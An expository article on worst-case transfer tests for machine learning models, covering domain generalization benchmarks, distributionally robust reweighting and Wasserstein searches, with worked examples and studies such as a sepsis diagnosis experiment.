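# Worst-case transfer tests: searching within a fixed radius for the domain shift that breaks a model

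## What a worst-case transfer test is

A worst-case transfer test evaluates a machine learning model that will have to work on data unlike its training data. The tester sets a limit on how much the data may change, then searches within that limit for the change that most reduces the model's performance. Ordinary evaluation measures accuracy on a second dataset, so the result depends more on which changes that dataset happens to contain.

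Models do fail under such changes. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cites systems trained on one hospital's data that did not generalise to other health centres, and self-driving systems that perform poorly when the light or the weather changes. Models often fail because they rely on shortcuts. For example, a network can learn to recognise an animal partly by its background, which readily changes at a new site.

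### Domains, and training on several of them

The PACS image collection illustrates the vocabulary. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduces it as a set of 9,991 images in seven categories (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) and four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch). The model has to name what each image shows, whatever its style.

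Each style is one domain. Formally, a domain is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, so it determines how often each image appears with each label. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) splits the difference between two domains into a difference in label frequencies and a difference in what each class looks like. The sketches and photos in PACS differ in both ways. A sketched horse is a few black lines, and the seven classes appear in different proportions. Not every numerical difference creates a new domain. Unit conversion and normalization don't change the process that generates the data, as *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) notes, but new users, devices or recording protocols do.

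A source domain is one the developer trains on, and a target domain is one the model later has to work on. Domain generalization means training on several source domains to do well on a target domain from which the developer has no images during training, not even unlabelled ones. Li and colleagues chose sketches and paintings because some styles of art may have too few examples to train on, whereas more photos can be collected.

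The simplest way to train a network is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts the network to minimize its average loss over all the source images. The loss is a number assigned to each prediction, higher for worse predictions. ERM pools the images and ignores which domain each one came from. It is the usual baseline, and it is hard to beat.

A network of this kind has a featurizer, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which classifies the image from those features. Gupta and Sethi (2026) trained one in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* with 2,048 features per image and a linear head. For the seven PACS classes, the head has 14,343 adjustable parameters: 2,048 weights and one offset for each class. One of the two tests below searches only these parameters, which are a tiny fraction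 of the whole network.

### The standard benchmark

In the usual procedure, a researcher trains a model on all but one domain and tests it on the one held out, which stands in for the unseen target. With photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, for example, the researcher might train on the first three and measure accuracy on the sketches. The researcher repeats this until each domain has been the target once. The main result is the average of the four accuracies.

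Most of the care goes into keeping the hidden domain from influencing training. A researcher who chooses the learning rate or the stopping point by looking at sketch accuracy has let information about the target into training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, partly to prevent this. They split every domain 80/20, used the larger parts for training and final evaluation and the smaller parts for choosing settings, and drew 20 random settings for each method and each hidden domain. They compared three rules for choosing among the resulting models, and they say that the one that uses the hidden domain is not a valid way to benchmark. They ran the entire study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Gupta and Sethi still follow the same scheme in 2026, choosing the stopping point on the three source domains before measuring target accuracy.

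This is a sound way to compare training methods on PACS, but it gives little evidence about how a model will perform on a new domain. It yields four scores, one for each style, and none measures accuracy on woodcuts or night-time photos. The average also hides differences between styles. DomainBed's ERM, for example, scored 97.8% on photos and 78.0% on cartoons. Gupta and Sethi say that their own scores describe a fixed set of four benchmarks and do not generalize to unseen ones.

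The result of a transfer test can depend on which domains it includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label. Its three domains are named +90%, +80% and −90%, for the strength and direction of the correlation. Standard methods learn to use the colour, so they do badly on the −90% domain, where the correlation is reversed. They keep high accuracy on the two positive domains, and a test on those alone would miss the problem. Adding a −80% domain brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median.

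Larger collections are of limited help because most image datasets for this purpose cover a single kind of shift, such as style in PACS, according to Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The hidden domain also may not be truly unseen, because researchers start from pretrained networks. The usual definition of domain generalization does not address this practice, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023). *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains in standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and that the large image-and-text model CLIP already classifies their images well without any training on them. The paper suggests that CLIP does well because similar images were in its pretraining data.

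Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, argue that collecting domains that differ in planned ways is often too expensive and sometimes impossible. In their example of a loan-approval model, nobody can ethically force customers to change their spending habits to create a test set.

### The worst-case question

The alternative is to define a whole neighbourhood of possible domains and look for the worst one in it. Write P for the source distribution, f for the model, ℓ for the loss, and D(Q, P) for a divergence, meaning here any number that expresses how far a distribution Q lies from P. The worst-case risk of f is

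$$R_\rho(f)\;=\;\sup_{Q\,:\,D(Q,P)\,\le\,\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The worst-case risk is the model's highest average loss over all distributions Q whose divergence from the source is at most ρ, the distribution radius. ("Sup", for supremum, is the maximum, or the value the losses approach if none reaches it.) With most divergences, ρ = 0 leaves only the source distribution, so the worst-case risk is the ordinary expected loss. As ρ grows, the neighbourhood includes more distributions, so the worst-case risk can only rise or stay the same.

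The formula comes from distributionally robust optimization. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. In that field, computing the supremum is one part of a larger problem, which is to choose the decision or model with the lowest worst-case loss. A worst-case transfer test computes only the supremum, for a fixed model. This is still hard because the search covers infinitely many distributions.

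The measure of distance matters as much as the radius. Three measures are common, and a toy source domain that is half dogs and half horses can illustrate them.

- **Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the new domain has 80% horses and 20% dogs, it is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. For the same change it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.
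- **Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If every source photo has brightness 0.5 and every new photo has brightness 0.6, with nothing else different, it is 0.1.

Suppose a model mislabels 2% of the dogs and 30% of the horses, so its error on the even mix is 16%. If the tester can vary only the mix of classes, within a total variation distance of 0.3 from the even mix, the worst case is 80% horses, where the error is 24.4%.

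For a sense of scale, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, computed the total variation between the label mixes of the PACS domains and got 0.11 for photos against paintings and 0.37 for photos against sketches. Those figures ignore the images entirely. (Some definitions leave out the half, including the one in the same paper's appendix, and this doubles every value. A radius in total variation is ambiguous until the reader knows which convention applies.)

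The brightness example shows that the three measures can disagree badly. A person might not be able to tell those two sets of photos apart, but because no photo of brightness 0.6 ever occurs in the source, their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, and their KL divergence is infinite. A KL neighbourhood contains only new mixtures of examples that the source domain could already produce, while a Wasserstein neighbourhood also contains slightly altered examples.

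### Two searches that look alike

Everything described so far keeps the model fixed and changes the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues take this approach, and compare themselves to a third-party reviewer who receives a finished model and one test dataset. The reviewer might ask how a diagnostic model would perform in a hospital where doctors order a certain blood test less often for the same patients. Answering this doesn't require data from that hospital.

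The other search keeps the data fixed and varies part of the model. Zhang and colleagues do this in their 2021 work, which defined "transferability" in domain generalization and gave a way to measure it. The two searches are easy to confuse because both maximize something within a radius and resemble an attack. Zhang and colleagues, however, use real domains with real labels instead of searching for a new domain. They keep the featurizer fixed and search among heads close to the learned one for a head that still does well on one domain but does badly on another. They search over heads because source data alone cannot separate two that perform equally well on it, so a developer could have ended up with either. They argue that if features transfer, every head that is nearly the best on the source should also be nearly the best on the target. Their transfer measure quantifies how far this fails.

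| | Search over distributions | Search over heads |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | The whole model | The real domains and the featurizer |
| Varies | The data distribution Q | The parameters of the head |
| Limit | Distribution radius ρ | Classifier radius δ |
| Labelled target data | Not necessary | Necessary |
| What a failure is | A shifted distribution on which this model does badly | A nearby head that does well on one domain and badly on another |

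On PACS, with sketches as the target, the first search would remix or alter photos, paintings and cartoons until the trained model failed. The second would leave the images unchanged and slightly adjust the parameters of the head, looking for values at which the model still classifies photos correctly but misclassifies sketches.

The two radii are unrelated. The classifier radius δ is a Euclidean distance between two lists of parameters, and it doesn't measure how different two hospitals are. Zhang and colleagues report some of their results at δ = 2, which would be meaningless as a total variation radius because total variation can't exceed 1.

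The word "transferability" is also confusing because it has an older, broader meaning. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean how well any knowledge from one task, such as a pretrained model or a dataset, helps with learning another. Much of the literature on transferability in this sense is about choosing which pretrained model to start from, and doesn't involve a worst case.

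### What a search can prove

Both searches give stronger evidence when they find a failure than when they don't. If a tester finds a distribution within ρ on which the model's loss is unacceptable, then, sampling error aside, the claim that the model performs acceptably on every distribution within ρ is false. The same reasoning applies if the tester finds a head within δ that does well on photos but badly on sketches.

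A counterexample refutes only the claim being tested. Its distribution may never occur in a real hospital. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which the unconstrained worst case is a clinic that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. Similarly, finding a bad head close to the learned one does not show that the learned head is bad.

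Failing to find a shift that breaks the model proves much less. The search may have missed the worst case, since finding the worst shift by reweighting examples is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always succeeds. The data may also lack the relevant cases. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department records, which cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care because some events there never happen in an emergency department. Zhang and colleagues write that their method "can only disprove" transferability, and warn against treating passing the test as a guarantee.

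For certain losses and neighbourhoods, Kuhn and colleagues show how to compute the supremum exactly or bound it from above. A low upper bound certifies the model for every distribution within ρ, which a search cannot do. It certifies nothing beyond ρ, where the domain that matters may lie. If the photos, paintings and cartoons could never include an image that passes for a sketch, the KL divergence of the sketches from the source is infinite, so no finite radius includes them.

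## Searching for a worst case by reweighting existing examples

The simplest search over distributions changes only how often each source example occurs. Suppose a tester has 1,000 labelled images from the source domain and has recorded the model's loss on each. The tester gives every image a weight, keeping the average weight at 1. An image with weight 3 counts as if it were three times as common, and an image with weight 0 drops out. The model's loss in the new domain is the weighted average of the recorded losses, so the tester doesn't need to collect more data or run the model again.

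The weight of an example is the ratio r = q/p of its probability in the new domain Q to its probability in the source P, so the expected loss in the new domain is E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[rℓ]. To find the worst domain, the tester looks for the weights that maximize this loss. With no limit on the weights, the tester would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss, so the result depends heavily on the limit.

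### Two ways to limit the weights

One option is to bound an f-divergence, which averages some penalty on the weights:

$$D_\varphi(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\varphi(r)\big],\qquad \varphi \text{ convex},\ \varphi(1)=0$$

The penalty is usually written f, which gives f-divergences their name, but here it is φ because f denotes the model. Choosing φ(r) = r ln r gives the KL divergence, φ(r) = ½|r − 1| gives total variation, and φ(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. An f-divergence ball of radius ρ contains every reweighting whose divergence from the source is at most ρ, so the choice of φ affects which reweightings are included. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) studies a family in which φ grows like the k-th power of the weight. A larger k penalizes heavy weights more, so the ball shrinks and the worst case becomes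 milder.

The other option is to ask for the worst subpopulation of a given size. Here Q may be any part of the source population that makes up at least a fraction α of it. Formally, P must be a mixture aQ + (1 − a)Q′ with a ≥ α, which is the same as requiring that no weight exceed 1/α. For the worst 20%, no example may count more than five times. This is also a ball, as Subbaswamy and colleagues show, if one measures divergence by the logarithm of the largest weight. The radius for 20% is ln 5, or about 1.61. A subpopulation size is much easier to explain to a hospital than a radius in KL divergence, although choosing one is a problem of its own. (Subbaswamy and colleagues write 1 − α for the size that is α here.)

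### Reducing the search to one number

There are infinitely many subpopulations of size α, but the tester doesn't have to go through them. Take any number η and any Q whose weights stay below 1/α. Writing (x)₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\eta+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]$$

The first step discards the negative values of ℓ − η, and the second raises every weight to its maximum. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The bound is exact when η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α of examples from the rest. At that η, the tester can give weight 1/α to the examples above the line and 0 to those below it, and both inequalities become equalities. (If many examples tie at the line, some of them get part of the weight.) So

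$$R_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

This is the dual form of the search, which minimizes over one number instead of maximizing over distributions. Its value, known in finance as the conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples.

For f-divergence balls, Duchi and Namkoong give a dual with two unknown numbers. For common divergences one can solve for one of them by hand. With their family and k > 1, what remains is

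$$R_\rho=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+c\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{\,k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad k_*=\tfrac{k}{k-1},\quad c=\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}$$

Again, only losses above a threshold count, but the largest now count more than proportionally. For KL divergence, the dual reduces to minimizing λρ + λ ln E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] over λ > 0, and the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ).

A computer solves these problems quickly. Worst-case reweighting is NP-hard in general only when the weights must be determined by a set of shift parameters, as in the parametric method described below.

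### A classifier with 10% error

Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of the source examples, and the tester uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The worst 20% of the population consists of all the mistakes plus an equal number of correct answers, so its error is 50%. The dual gives the same error, since the best threshold is η = 0 and the bound there is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

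In a KL ball, the worst distribution multiplies the frequency of all mistakes by one constant and that of all correct answers by another. Raising the error from e to e′ in this way costs a divergence of

$$e'\ln\frac{e'}{e}+(1-e')\ln\frac{1-e'}{1-e}$$

The unit is the nat, which just means that the logarithms are natural ones. For e = 10% the figures are as follows.

| Worst-case error | KL radius that allows it (nats) | Subpopulation size that allows it |
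|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.044 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.154 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.511 | 20% |
| 100% | 2.303 | 10% |

A radius of 0.044 looks tiny, but it is enough to double the error.

### Why free reweighting cannot reorder models

This calculation uses only the classifier's average error, so the result is the same whether the mistakes are scattered at random or all fall on horses. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the same is true for every f-divergence ball. With 0-1 loss and free reweighting of inputs and labels together, a model with lower average error always has lower worst-case error, until the worst case reaches 100% and models tie.

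Some worst-case reweighting has only two weights, one shared by all the mistakes and one shared by all the correct answers. To prove this, we start with any worst-case weights and replace the weight of every mistake with the average weight of the mistakes, then do the same for the correct answers. The expected error stays the same, and the divergence cannot rise because φ is convex. The two resulting weights depend only on the radius and the average error.

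A serious problem for the test is that ranking ten classifiers by worst-case error in a KL ball gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary test accuracy.

The result doesn't extend to graded losses. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on every example, and another has a loss of 1 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.1 overall, but on their worst 20% of examples they average 0.1 and 0.5. Duchi and Namkoong train models to minimize this kind of worst-case loss, a goal they call uniform performance. In one simulation, they fitted a linear regression to 2,000 points in which one input had a different effect in 5% of cases. As they increased ρ, the 90th percentile of the loss fell and the average rose slightly. In another simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points with 10% of the labels flipped, then rotated the true boundary between the classes. ERM had the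 lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust setting had the lowest under large rotations.

They measured that second result in hinge loss, a graded loss common in training, rather than in errors. A lower worst-case training loss need not mean fewer errors. Hu and colleagues show that, for binary classifiers, training against free reweighting leads to solutions that ERM could also reach with a steeper loss that is more sensitive to outliers. They compared the two methods on eight datasets by the error under the worst change in class frequencies. Reweighted training did worse than ERM on five, better on two and the same on one.

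### Reweighting groups

The remedy is to restrict what the weights can depend on. Hu and colleagues have the tester sort the examples into groups, by class, subcategory, time or place of collection, and then reweight whole groups. The examples within a group keep their relative frequencies, so the tester can no longer pick out the mistakes one by one. With the Pearson divergence and a fairly small radius, the worst-case error has a simple form:

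$$R_\rho=R+\sqrt{\rho}\times(\text{standard deviation of the error across groups})$$

Here R is the average error, and the standard deviation weights each group by its frequency. If the source domain is half dogs and half horses, a model with 2% error on dogs and 18% on horses averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. At ρ = 0.25 its worst case is 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14%, which occurs when three quarters of the animals are horses. A second model with 11% error on both animals has a higher average error but a lower worst case, since both are 11%.

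The restriction also makes the worst-case error far less extreme. Hu and colleagues used a KL radius of 0.5. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ERM had 10.0% error, which free reweighting at that radius would raise to just under 50%. When only the class frequencies could change, the worst-case error was 14.4%. Training against this restricted worst case cut the worst-case error on the "letter" dataset from 36.6% to 22.5%, but raised the average error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

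Someone has to choose the groups, and the obvious choices may miss the problem. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varies much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. Their method therefore lets the tester name attributes, which may be continuous, and searches over every subpopulation that those attributes can define. This is the same as free reweighting if the attributes include the whole input and the label, and close to an ordinary breakdown by group if there is only one attribute.

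### Fixing some variables and letting others change

Even with a well-chosen set of attributes, a search can combine changes that have different causes. In the earlier example of doctors who order a blood test less often for the same patients, a search over all the inputs would also change the mix of patients. When Subbaswamy and colleagues ran such a search on a real diagnostic model, the worst 60% of patients had a substantially different age distribution from the full sample.

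They avoid this by dividing the variables into three sets. The immutable variables Z keep their distribution. The mutable variables W may change their distribution given Z. The remaining variables V follow from W and Z as before. The joint distribution is

$$P(V\mid W,Z)\;P(W\mid Z)\;P(Z)$$

and the search replaces only the middle factor. For the blood test, W is the decision to order it, and Z holds whatever doctors consider when deciding. If Z contains enough of those variables to rule out confounding, the tester can read the result as the effect of a change in hospital policy.

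The tester then looks for the worst subpopulation of size α under one extra condition: it must contain the same fraction α of every kind of patient. Let h(W, Z), between 0 and 1, be the share of patients with given values of W and Z that the subpopulation includes, and μ(W, Z) the model's average loss on such patients. The worst-case risk is

$$R_\alpha=\sup_{h}\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\mid Z\big]=\alpha$$

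If the subpopulation includes 20% of the 70-year-olds and 20% of the 30-year-olds, the age distribution cannot change. The dual has the same form as before, except that the single threshold η becomes a function η(Z), with one threshold for each kind of patient.

### The Worst-Case Sampler

Computing this from data is harder than it looks, because nobody observes μ. The tester sees one loss per patient, not the average loss over all patients with the same attributes, and has to estimate μ with a second machine learning model. That model's errors then distort the result. The algorithm of Subbaswamy and colleagues, the Worst-Case Sampler, tries to limit the damage:

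1. Split the test data into K parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to fit an estimate μ̂ of the average loss given W and Z, and then an estimate η̂ of the threshold given Z.
3. In the fold left out, select the patients whose predicted loss μ̂ exceeds their threshold η̂. Set ĥ = 1 for them and 0 for everybody else.
4. Average the following quantity over all patients:

$$\hat\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+\;+\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\hat h\,(\ell-\hat\mu)$$

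The first two terms are the dual with estimates plugged in. The last term corrects for error in μ̂. If μ̂ predicts a loss of 10% for the selected patients and their real loss is 14%, this term adds the difference. The algorithm also uses cross-fitting, which means it fits its estimates on some folds and evaluates them on another, so that no estimate is evaluated on the data that produced it.

Subbaswamy and colleagues call the result "debiased", meaning that small errors in μ̂ and η̂ affect it only to second order. They prove that the result's error shrinks like 1/√N with N patients, under conditions on how fast μ̂ and η̂ improve, and they derive confidence intervals. They also warn that for small subpopulations, the variance grows like 1/α² and a heavily smoothed μ̂ can miss a rare region of high loss, which makes the algorithm underestimate the worst case.

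Li and colleagues dispute the proof, writing that the estimator does not appear to be debiased because it estimates the threshold separately without adding a correction for it. Their version recomputes the threshold on the evaluation fold. The objection seems weaker than it sounds, because the true threshold minimizes the dual. The slope of the dual is zero there, so a small error in the estimated threshold η̂ has no first-order effect. The disputed calculation ends with this same step. Until somebody settles the matter, a cautious tester could use Li and colleagues' version, which has its own theorem on confidence intervals.

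### The sepsis experiment

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on models for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency department visits to one hospital over four years, with 17 features per visit. Sepsis occurred in 2.1% of visits. They set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation, held demographics and disease status fixed, and let only lab test ordering change.

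They then compared the estimate with the model's accuracy at a second hospital, where the patients were similar but doctors ordered the test for 23% of them, against 11% at the first. Among the first hospital's worst-case subpopulations, the one of size 0.39 also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation roughly matched its real accuracy at the second hospital, which fell well within the 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of hospitals, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to know which subpopulation size to use.

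The search also helped explain why the model failed. In smaller worst-case subpopulations, the correlation between having sepsis and getting the test was weaker. The model does worse where doctors test widely than where they test selectively. However, doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and the model beat qSOFA, a simple score clinicians use to spot deteriorating patients, on all of these subpopulations.

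The researchers also trained a second model to be insensitive to test ordering. It did better on its worst case than the first model did on its own. The difference was significant only for subpopulations of 10% or less. At 10%, the evaluation uses 1,000 patients, about 21 of whom have sepsis.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. Because the search holds disease status fixed, every subpopulation has the same 2.1% rate of sepsis. A model that always predicts "no sepsis" would score 97.9% on all of them, so it would appear perfectly robust in the test. A loss that penalized missed cases more heavily would fix this without changing the method.

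### When the worst 20% is absurd

Holding some variables fixed doesn't guarantee a realistic worst case. Thams, Oberst and Sontag show this in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* with a simulated clinic where half the patients are sick. Doctors order a lab test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, and a model predicts disease from whether the test was ordered and from its result. The model is right about 75% of the time.

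When the tester searches for the worst 20% with disease status fixed, they must keep 20% of the healthy patients and 20% of the sick ones, but may choose which. Since 27% of the healthy patients had the test, the tester can fill the healthy quota entirely with tested patients. Similarly, 27% of the sick patients did not have the test, so the tester can fill the sick quota entirely with untested ones. The result is a clinic that tests every healthy patient and no sick one, and this is possible at any size below 27%. A tester could choose 20% because it sounds moderate, without realizing that the search then includes a clinic nobody would run.

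### Parametric shifts

Thams and colleagues have the tester write down a formula for the change instead. If σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and a(Y) is the current log-odds of ordering the test for a patient with disease status Y, the shifted clinic orders it with probability

$$\sigma\big(a(Y)+s_0+s_1Y\big)$$

The number s₀ raises or lowers testing for everyone, and s₁ changes it further for the sick. Each pair (s₀, s₁) defines a complete new domain, and the evaluator searches over pairs within stated bounds. The same approach works for any variable whose conditional distribution belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution and all distributions over finitely many categories.

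In the simulated clinic example, a hypothetical tester refines the bounds with medical experts. With no bounds, the search finds the absurd clinic again, where accuracy is 16%. With s₁ between −1 and 1, the worst clinic tests nobody, and accuracy is 50%. With s₁ at 0 and s₀ at least −1.05, the overall testing rate can fall by at most about 20 percentage points, and worst-case accuracy is 69%. The experts can see what each bound means and reject a clinic that could not exist. But tightening the bounds changes the verdict on the same model from disastrous to fine. A developer who wanted the model to pass could keep finding reasons to tighten them, so it would be wise to set the bounds before seeing the results.

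The search itself is difficult. The tester could reweight the data for each candidate shift and look for the highest loss, but this is the problem that is NP-hard in general, and the estimates can be very noisy. In an example where the mean of a normally distributed variable moves by s, their variance grows roughly like exp(s²). Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation around the source distribution:

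$$\mathbb{E}_s[\ell]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[\ell]+s^\top g+\tfrac12\,s^\top H s$$

The vector g and matrix H come from covariances in the source data. If, among otherwise similar patients, those who had the test tend to have higher losses, g is positive and more testing will raise the average loss. Efficient algorithms can find the maximum of this quadratic over all s up to a given length. The approximation gets worse as the shift gets larger.

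To check it, they needed domains in which they could measure the true loss, so they made synthetic ones. They trained an image generator on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and used it to generate faces with chosen attributes such as baldness, glasses or lipstick. They trained a network to classify gender from these faces. The shift had 31 parameters, which set how often each attribute occurred given others such as age and gender. The length of the shift could be at most 2.

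The classifier's accuracy on the source distribution was 91.2%. Over 100 repetitions, the shifts found by the quadratic method lowered it to 87.4% on average, compared with 88.9% for direct reweighting. The quadratic method found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 runs and took 0.01 seconds, while direct reweighting took 2.14. One typical shift raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and cut the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. This shift was more damaging than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. With a maximum length of 8, accuracy dropped by 23% on average.

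Direct reweighting also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it selected, predicting 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. The quadratic method was closer, predicting 86.3% against a true 87.4%. A search that maximizes a noisy estimate of loss tends to select shifts where noise inflates the estimate, so it can indicate a failure that isn't there. Thams and colleagues could measure the true accuracy because they could generate new images from the shifted domain. A tester with real patients can't do that, but should at least re-estimate the loss under the chosen shift on data not used to choose it.

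### Situations missing from the data

Reweighting cannot create a situation absent from the data, as with intensive care and the emergency department records. Thams and colleagues add that their method can vary the attributes of an image but not what images with given attributes look like, so it cannot simulate a new camera that records the same attributes in different colours.

A larger radius doesn't let reweighting reach situations absent from the data. With N examples, the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one of them, at a KL divergence of ln N from the original sample. For 10,000 patients that is 9.2 nats, and any larger radius gives the same answer. Rare situations are nearly as much of a problem as absent ones. If the data include three patients of some kind, the tester can give them any weight, but the estimated loss for that kind will still be based on only three patients.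 To test a model on images unlike any in the source data, the tester has to alter the examples themselves, as searches within a Wasserstein distance do.

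## Searching for a worst case by altering examples

In this search, the tester changes each source image to raise the model's loss, keeps the label, and treats the altered images as the new domain. Without a constraint, every picture of a horse could become whichever image the model gets most wrong, so the tester gives each alteration a score that grows with its size and keeps the average score within a fixed limit.

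### The Wasserstein ball

Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of changing the labelled example z₀ into z. A common choice is the squared Euclidean distance between the two inputs, with an infinite cost for changing the label. With this cost in place of plain distance, the Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan π for turning the source P into a new domain Q:

$$W_c(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(Z,Z_0)\big],\qquad Z\sim Q,\; Z_0\sim P$$

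The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution Q that can be reached from the original by moving examples an average distance of at most ρ. Because only the average is limited, the tester may leave most images alone and change a few drastically. If distances are squared, ρ is in squared units too, so moving every example by 0.1 gives an average of 0.01.

### Replacing the limit with a price

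The search becomes easier if the tester pays a price γ for each unit of cost, because each example then becomes a separate problem. Define

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

This is the highest loss the tester can reach from z₀ after paying for the move. It follows that ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀) for every pair of examples. Averaging over the cheapest plan for any Q in the ball gives

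$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\,W_c(Q,P)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\rho$$

Every penalty on altering examples gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. When the loss and the measure of how far an example has moved are both continuous, the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) use this duality result to build a practical method in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

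The tester picks a penalty weight γ and, for each example z₀, uses gradient ascent to look for the altered example z that maximizes ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀). The average of c(z, z₀) over all examples is the radius the search has reached. If gradient ascent found the true maximum for every example, the average loss on the altered examples is exactly the worst-case risk at that radius. Repeating this with several values of γ gives a curve of worst-case risk against radius.

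### One horse, step by step

Suppose a model has two inputs and labels an animal a horse when its score s = 2x₁ + x₂ is positive. The loss for a horse is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). A horse at (1, 0) has a score of 2 and a loss of 0.127.

The gradient of the loss at the starting point is (−0.238, −0.119), which points straight at the boundary between the classes. The distance term has no slope there, so one step of size 0.5 along the loss gradient moves the horse to (0.881, −0.060). Its loss is now 0.167 and the squared distance is 0.018. With a penalty weight of 1, subtracting the distance penalty leaves 0.150, up from 0.127. Further steps end at (0.828, −0.086), where the loss is 0.189 and the squared distance is 0.037.

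Halving the penalty on distance moves the best position to (−0.871, −0.936) and increases the distance moved from 0.19 to 2.09. The model misclassifies the horse there as a dog with high confidence. A tester who tries only a few penalties could jump from a negligible shift to a large one, and should report the radius reached as well as the penalty.

Gradient ascent is reliable when the objective has a single peak. The distance term subtracts 2γ from the curvature of the loss in every direction, so a penalty γ above half the largest curvature guarantees a single peak. Here the largest curvature is 1.25, so any γ above 0.625 is large enough. Sinha and colleagues prove a similar result for deep networks with smooth losses when γ is large, which corresponds to a small radius. They recommend smoother units than ReLUs, the common units that replace negative values with zero, because finding the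 worst alteration is NP-hard for ReLU networks. On MNIST with smoother units, the objective was concave for 98% of the training images at the γ they chose. They describe their method as a heuristic at larger radii.

### Counting errors

Unlike free reweighting, moving examples can distinguish between models with the same average error, because the worst-case error also depends on how close the correctly classified examples are to the boundary. Suppose two models each have 10% error. The first model's correctly classified examples all lie at a squared distance of 1 from its boundary, and the second's all lie at 4. With ρ = 0.2, the tester can push 20% of all examples across the first boundary but only 5% across the second, so the worst-case errors are 30% and 15%.

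Sinha and colleagues trained a network on MNIST in five ways, and each version had at least 99% accuracy on the ordinary test set. When they altered the test images to raise the loss, the version trained by ERM made more errors than the other four.

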